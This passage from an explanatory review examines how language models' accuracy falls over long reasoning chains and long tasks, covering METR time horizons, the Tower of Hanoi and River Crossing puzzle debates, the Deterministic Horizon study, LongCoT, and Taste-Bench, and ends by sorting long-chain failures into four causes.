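so two runs of length t are equivalent to one run of length 2^(1/k)·t. For one-hour tasks this is 3.2 hours at k = 0.6, 2 hours at k = 1 and 1.4 hours at k = 2. Z has the same place on both sides, which is why the mix of difficulties doesn't matter.

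Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs. In more than 600 combinations of model and analysis, no 95% interval indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older release, which include the thinking models o3 and GPT-5, the intervals indicated a rising hazard. Runs launched together may fail together for technical reasons, so Zhao repeated that analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches and got the same result for all five models.

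The results from the newer release are less clear. In the main analysis, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals that indicated a rising hazard, but only three of five did with runs from different batches. When Zhao kept only tasks whose human times came from people who had attempted them, none of the ten did. A simpler figure that Zhao cites from Merlet Echavarría supports the main analysis. The 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding in a single attempt, whereas it would be 4 times shorter if hazards were constant within tasks.

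Self-conditioning or an overfull context would produce a rising hazard. But Zhao's method treats a four-hour task as a two-hour task that continues for two more hours. If longer tasks also tend to be harder per minute, perhaps because they involve more difficult ideas, the same pattern would appear without any change during a run. METR's data contain each task at only one length, so they can't rule this out. Nor can they rule out recovery, which the growing difficulty of longer tasks might hide.

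### Horizons beyond a day's work

The tasks behind these analyses are now too easy to measure the strongest current models reliably. METR last added a model to that series in May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In a research note, METR (2026) reports that the results increasingly depend on choices in the analysis as models solve most of the tasks. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

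The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore much more certain than any model's position on it, and a model's position relative to the baseline is even less certain.

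*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's new evaluations. These add far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential growth continued for some abilities, but models were weaker on work that required judgement. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A hazard rate may be the wrong way to describe such failures, because a poor idea at the start can spoil the result even if every later step is correct.

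### Above, on and below

| Result | Kind of model | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *R-HORIZON*, most chains | Thinking | Below |
| *R-HORIZON*, Qwen3-235B on AIME 2024 | Thinking | On, or slightly below |
| *R-HORIZON*, after training on chains of four | Thinking | Below, but much closer |
| Complexity Ceiling Benchmark | Standard | Mostly on, within the noise; one result clearly above |
| METR, one success curve per model | Both | Above a constant hazard on long tasks |
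| METR, repeated runs | Both | No sign of being above; some signs of being below |

The two results above the baseline don't show recovery. One comes from a standard model, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can explain the other.

Thinking models can correct their own mistakes without beating this baseline. *R-HORIZON* treats each whole problem as one step, so when a model fixes a mistake while solving a problem, its single-problem accuracy rises, and so does the baseline for the chain. To exceed that baseline, a model would have to go back and correct its answer to an earlier problem, which these models seldom try. The same models might do much better than a baseline based on single additions or lines of algebra, but nobody has measured their accuracy on those steps.

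Zhao suggests an experiment on real tasks that could separate the explanations. Researchers would cut a task off at several points, run each version many times, and plant errors in some of the runs. Comparing the lengths would show whether the hazard changes within a task, and the planted errors would show how much of any change comes from recovery.

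## Tasks on which longer thinking fails

The best-known case against thinking models is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at Apple published less than a year after the first such models appeared. It tested models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made any size: Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, it takes actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

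On the smallest puzzles, standard models did about as well as thinking models, or better, and used fewer tokens. Thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both solved almost none of the large ones. As the puzzles grew, the thinking models at first wrote longer chains of thought, then wrote shorter ones near the size at which they began to fail, although most were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens.

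Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle drops more sharply than compounding errors alone would explain. With thinking on, it solved the seven-disk version a little less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disk version, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* Seven disks take 127 moves and eight take 255, so a constant error rate per move that gives 80% success with seven disks would give 64% with eight. At that error rate, only 7% of attempts would contain a mistake in the first 40 moves, yet with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40. Claude also went wrong sooner with 12 disks (before move 50) than with 10 (after move 100), although a constant error rate would make the first mistake equally early in both. Something about the larger puzzles therefore made each move less reliable.

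### Replies to the puzzle results

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objects that models sometimes stop on purpose, with some writing that the pattern continues and that they will not list every move. But at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list every move for 12 disks, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before that. Lawsen attributes these early failures to models misjudging how much they can write. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes too early for any length limit to matter. Unlucky sampling doesn't explain the failures either, because DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at temperature 0.

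Lawsen also found that the experiment included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, and counted every attempt at them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these puzzles, but they point out that most of their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. The model had little trouble with two-seat boats and reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which needs about 200 moves. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, so the model can repeat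 a simple routine. With three seats and five pairs, few sequences of moves avoid a forbidden combination.

Their results on the Tower of Hanoi were less favourable to the models. To test whether the length of the answer was the problem, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one had ended. Gemini still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, the pair struggled from four disks on, often moving disks back and forth legally but getting no closer to the goal.

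GPT-4.1 mini completed the 20-disk puzzle with one move per call, but it was given a rule for choosing the next move, and every answer was decided by a vote. Gemini had to work out at each stage how far the solution had progressed and what came next.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a complete algorithm in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before, on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, told Marcus that the models only had to follow the steps and that their process was "not logical and intelligent". The result might depend on the algorithm. The well-known one for the Tower of Hanoi is recursive: move all the disks except the largest out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top. Moving the smaller stack requires the same procedure, so a model that follows the algorithm has to keep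 track of several unfinished instructions at once. The rule that GPT-4.1 mini used doesn't require this.

Sinha and colleagues reply that the failures lie in execution, which defends the models' ability to reason. But they concede the point about compounding errors, because these models could not carry out a few hundred known steps in one chain.

Lawsen's most practical objection is that nobody needs the model to write out the moves. When asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, and running it prints all 32,767 moves. Lawsen admits that the trials were too few for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning, and they compare it to using software in a calculus exam. Marcus concludes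 that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms, but a model that can write the algorithm doesn't have to replace it. A computer runs the last move as reliably as the first, so success depends on whether the program is correct and hardly at all on the length of the task.

### An error rate that grows with depth

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a stronger version of Apple's argument. Guo, Wu and Yiu tested 12 models on tasks in which one wrong step spoils the result. In the main task, the model gets a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and has to put them in a target order by swapping neighbours. For example, it can turn C A B into A B C by swapping the first two items, which gives A C B, and then the last two. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, which is two in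 this example. The puzzles went up to a depth of 60, and any sequence of swaps that reached the target counted as correct.

Accuracy fell faster with depth than a constant error rate predicts. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10. The compounding baseline then predicts 0.78³, or 47%, at depth 30, but it solved only 34%. Guo and colleagues explain this with an error rate that rises at every step:

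ε(d) = ε₀ + γ · d / L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ measures how fast the model loses track, and L is the number of steps over which it can still use its own earlier results. Only the ratio γ/L matters for the curve. For GPT-4o they use ε₀ = 2% and a rise of 0.1 percentage points per step. Adding up the error rates of m steps includes the sum 1 + 2 + … + m, which is m(m + 1)/2, so the chance of a perfect chain is at most

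exp(−ε₀ · m − γ · m(m + 1) / 2L)

In the ordinary baseline, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. The new term contains m², so doubling the length raises that term's part of the chance to roughly the fourth power.

| Steps | Constant 2% error | Rising error | GPT-4o, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 37% | 10% | below 10% beyond this depth |

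Guo and colleagues call the depth at which accuracy falls below 50% the deterministic horizon. It is about 22 steps for GPT-4o and ranges from 19 to 31 across the models. A constant 2% error rate per step would give GPT-4o a horizon of 35 steps. For 95% accuracy, the formula gives GPT-4o a horizon of only 2.4 steps.

Guo and colleagues chose the two parameters to fit this curve, so the close match in the table is expected. They did not measure error rates along individual chains. Like METR's longer tasks, the longer puzzles may be harder at every step, including the first. Sorting a row of eight never takes more than 28 swaps, so every puzzle that needs more has a longer row to keep track of. If the curve combines the three row lengths, the longer rows could account for part of the extra decline.

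The proposed mechanism is also uncertain. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation. Guo and colleagues found that these weights spread over more tokens as the chain grows, and that accuracy was lower where they were more spread out. But both change as the chain grows, so they would be correlated even if the spreading did not cause the errors. Guo and colleagues calculate that the measured spreading accounts for about 11% of the rise in error that their formula needs. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention to the important tokens, which they did not measure.

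### Handing the puzzle to a solver

Guo and colleagues also let the models use an exact solver. It uses breadth-first search, which checks every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on until it finds the target. On puzzles deeper than 20 steps, the 12 models solved 17–42% with a chain of thought and 76–94% with the solver. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Chain of thought | With solver | Depth at 50% accuracy |
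| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 78% | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 85% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 94% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 93% | 29 |

The solver solves the whole puzzle, so the model only has to pass it the problem and copy back the answer. The remaining failures came from formatting and copying. With the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 94% on the shallowest puzzles to 82% on the deepest, but far more slowly than without it.

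This is good evidence for using a solver where one exists, but weaker evidence about tasks that have no exact solver. Guo and colleagues describe the gap as an upper limit on the gain from delegation. The horizon shows only where unaided accuracy becomes too low for a given purpose, not where tools start to outperform thinking, since the solver did better at every depth.

The plain-language summary of *The Deterministic Horizon* says that more thinking "backfires" on such tasks and that harder training doesn't fix this. The experiments don't support the first claim. Accuracy fell as the puzzles got deeper, but that doesn't show what happens when the model thinks longer about the same puzzle. When the prompt encouraged longer reasoning, accuracy rose, though only by about one percentage point.

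The second claim rests on one model with 8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues trained it on 5,000 shortest solutions, and its accuracy on the deeper puzzles rose by 0.9 points. They acknowledge that they would need larger models and more data to tell whether the architecture or a lack of training limits performance. They also did not try reinforcement learning.

### A hundred additions but only 29 swaps

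DeepSeek-R1 can keep a running total through more than 100 additions with 80% accuracy, but on this task it falls to 50% accuracy at depth 29 and does only slightly better than Llama-3.3-70B, a standard model.

One reason is that the adding task supplies the plan, whereas the swapping puzzle gives only the start and the goal. The puzzle's depth is the number of swaps in the shortest solution, so a model that takes detours will make more swaps than that. A model can avoid detours by repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target, since each such swap brings the row one step closer to it. Planning is easy with this method, but a model that tries out swaps instead has to search for a solution.

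Tracking swaps in a row of items also involves a much larger state than keeping a running total. A running total over 100 words is one number between −9,900 and 9,900, which takes about 14 bits to store. A row of 16 items has about 21 trillion possible orders, so storing its order takes 44 bits. After each swap, the model has to copy the other 14 items correctly, and a row with a copying mistake can still look normal. Mixing up the state in this way was the main error in 35% of failed attempts.

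Guo and colleagues ran the thinking models at medium effort, so they consider the measured horizons lower limits. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The two measures in the table rank some models differently. Llama-3.3-70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o but solved fewer of the deep puzzles, so small differences between horizons mean little.

o3-mini, a small thinking model, had the highest horizon, 31, beating the larger o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that it was carrying out an implicit search over several steps, which gave it a higher horizon than its architecture alone would predict. They didn't test this. If they are right, a better way of thinking can extend the horizon, so the architecture alone doesn't determine it.

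Guo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks in which the model must maintain one exact state. They don't expect the same horizon in summarising, conversation or short word problems. They found horizons of 19 to 26 steps for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks drawn from software repair, web navigation and database queries, but they warn that the exact figures depend on the prompt and should be read as rough ranges.

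### Problems whose single steps are easy

*LongCoT*, a benchmark that Motwani and colleagues released in April 2026, tests long reasoning with 2,500 problems from chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short question and an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes many steps that depend on each other and can fill tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Leading models can do each step on its own, but when the benchmark was released, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%.

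A model can score low on a long task even when each step is easy. If it gets 97.7% of its steps right and never corrects a mistake, it would complete 9.8% of 100-step problems. The score alone can't show whether errors compounded in this way or the model organised the work badly.

Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, argue that the failures are mostly due to how people use the models. They tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of 500 easier problems, using a recursive language model. In this setup, the model can write and run code and call copies of itself on parts of the problem.

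| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With code and calls to itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% |

In chess and logic, the model could write a solver, much as the Tower of Hanoi models did. In mathematics and computer science, it often tried every possibility until the program crashed or ran out of time. It sometimes divided a problem sensibly among its copies but rarely checked their answers.

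Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read these attempts and write advice, with an explanation of how the problems are built, an invented worked example and a warning against brute force. With this advice, the same setup reached 65.6%. They wrote similar advice for GPT-5.2 working alone and revised it more often, but it generally made the results worse. They think the model then knew how to divide the problem but couldn't keep track of the parts in one chain of thought.

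That matches Apple's finding that putting an algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The gain to 65.6% probably overstates how well the method would do on new problems, since the advice came from attempts at the same test. But it does show that a model that scores low with one long chain can score much higher in a different setup.

No score for a newer model on the full benchmark seems to be public, so the 9.8% describes GPT-5.2 and not the models of late 2026. Such scores can become outdated quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must navigate unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

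### Does accuracy peak at a certain length?

Some researchers make a broader claim, that accuracy first rises with the amount of reasoning and then falls, in the shape of an upside-down U. A simple trade-off can produce this shape. Guo and colleagues describe a model by Wu and colleagues in which a task of difficulty T is divided into N steps, and a language model of ability M has an error rate of T/(NM) on each. More steps make each one easier. Suppose that every step also carries a 1% chance of a random slip (a figure chosen for illustration) and that nothing repairs errors. The chance of success is then

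(1 − T/(NM))ᴺ · 0.99ᴺ

| Steps (N) | Weaker model (T/M = 1) | Stronger model (T/M = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 55% |
| 4 | 30% | 56% |
| 8 | 32% | 55% |
| 20 | 29% | 49% |
| 40 | 24% | 40% |

The weaker model does best with about eight steps and the stronger one with about four. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the best length is shorter for more capable models. Beyond that length, the steps are already easy, and dividing them further mainly adds chances for error.

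Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, argue that every prompt has a maximum useful length of reasoning. In their theory, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor ρ and adds new noise with variance σ². If reasoning breaks down once the total variance exceeds a threshold Ψ, and the chain starts without error, the maximum length is

N* ≈ ln(1 + Ψ(ρ² − 1)/σ²) / (2 ln ρ)

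With ρ = 1.05 and a threshold 100 times the noise variance (again illustrative numbers), this gives a horizon of about 25 steps. Halving the noise variance raises the horizon only to 31 steps, whereas halving the error rate in the compounding baseline would double it. Gradual improvement therefore extends the horizon much less under this theory.

The pessimism comes from assuming that ρ is greater than 1, so errors always grow. If a model checks its work well enough to shrink old errors, ρ is below 1 and the variance levels off. At ρ = 0.95, the variance never exceeds about 10 times the noise variance, so it stays under the threshold however long the chain is. The theory gives a limit for reasoning that doesn't correct itself, but it can't show that thinking models have such a limit.

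Li, Wu and colleagues tested seven models, the newest of them o1-mini, on difficult mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked and then declined as they took votes among more chains or made a search tree deeper. This is limited evidence about longer thinking, because neither method is the same as letting a thinking model continue its own chain, and extra votes can lower accuracy without making any chain longer. They propose monitoring how widely attention spreads, replacing the reasoning with a short summary when the spread gets too high, and continuing from there. This approach scored 76.4% on a benchmark of long texts, three times the score of one earlier method. The summary removes old clutter but keeps any mistake the model fails to notice.

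In some clearer cases, the extra text itself causes the failure. One test in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to count relevant records in a text of 100,000 tokens that contained only one. The model was right in 22 of 30 attempts without thinking and in 14 of 30 with it. In 12 of the 16 failures with thinking, it hit a limit of 4,096 tokens, and nine of those 12 chains were repeating phrases. But with a setting that adapts the model to longer contexts, it was more accurate on average with thinking at every length tested. Shojaee and colleagues saw a milder waste of tokens on easy puzzles, where Claude often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones.

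### Choices whose consequences come later

Checking a step for longer can't reveal a fact that doesn't exist yet. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Tasteful Agent*, using decisions from real agents' work on software and machine-learning research. They looked for points where two attempts at the same task took different directions and one turned out better, or where an agent gave up one direction and succeeded with another. The model under test sees the work up to that point and must choose between the two directions.

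The Taste-Bench benchmark has 502 questions. Each model answers every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%.

Accuracy depended strongly on when the deciding evidence appeared. If a fact that ruled out one option was already in the record, the 14 models averaged 62.3%. If the evidence came only after a completed check or more substantial work, they averaged 21.0%. (A score below 25% doesn't mean that they chose worse than chance. A model that always prefers the first option would score zero.)

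Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting made almost no difference to accuracy, which fell by 0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose by 2.2 points for the related GPT-5.6 Luna. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of long and short answers, because only the effort changed between runs of the same questions. Both models wrote the most reasoning on the questions whose evidence came latest, which they also got wrong most often. The result covers only two models, though, and comes from single decisions in which the model couldn't run anything.

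In real work, an agent can often get the missing evidence by running a small experiment or trying both directions briefly. Experience can also supply some of it. Pan and colleagues trained a model on the reasoning of a teacher that had been told the better direction, and the trained model then made better choices on tasks it hadn't seen. This training couldn't have helped if the outcomes had been unpredictable at the time of the decision. For some of these questions, the model seems not to know how such projects usually turn out, and a longer chain of thought doesn't supply that knowledge.

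### Sorting the failures by cause

A wrong answer after a long chain can have at least four causes, and different remedies suit each.

| Cause | Clear example | What can help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost state: the model no longer has the right record of the current position | Miscopying a row of 16 items | A program or solver that stores the state |
| Unknown plan: the model doesn't know which step comes next | Continuing the Tower of Hanoi from the middle | A rule for the next step, or advice on dividing the problem |
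| Missing information: the deciding fact isn't in the context | Choosing a research direction before the results are in | An experiment, or training on past outcomes |
| Excess length: the model continues without making progress | Repeating phrases until the token limit | Stopping earlier |

The best way to find the cause of a failure is to supply one missing thing at a time. Apple's researchers supplied the plan and accuracy didn't change, which pointed to lost state as the cause, at least for that algorithm. On LongCoT-mini, GPT-5.2 needed both advice on the plan and the ability to run code. The advice didn't help while the model had to hold everything in one chain, and the ability to run code led to crashes in mathematics until the model also had the advice.

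Any of the first three causes can produce hard steps, which a model consistently gets wrong. Longer thinking helps with these steps only if it changes the information the model has or how the model records the state.

Even on a single task, attempts can fail for different reasons. When Guo and colleagues sorted the failed attempts at their puzzles, 35% had mixed up the state, 27% had applied a move incorrectly, 11% had gone round in circles, and 6% had lost all connection with the puzzle. The remaining 21% had stopped too early, so some of those might have succeeded with a longer chain.
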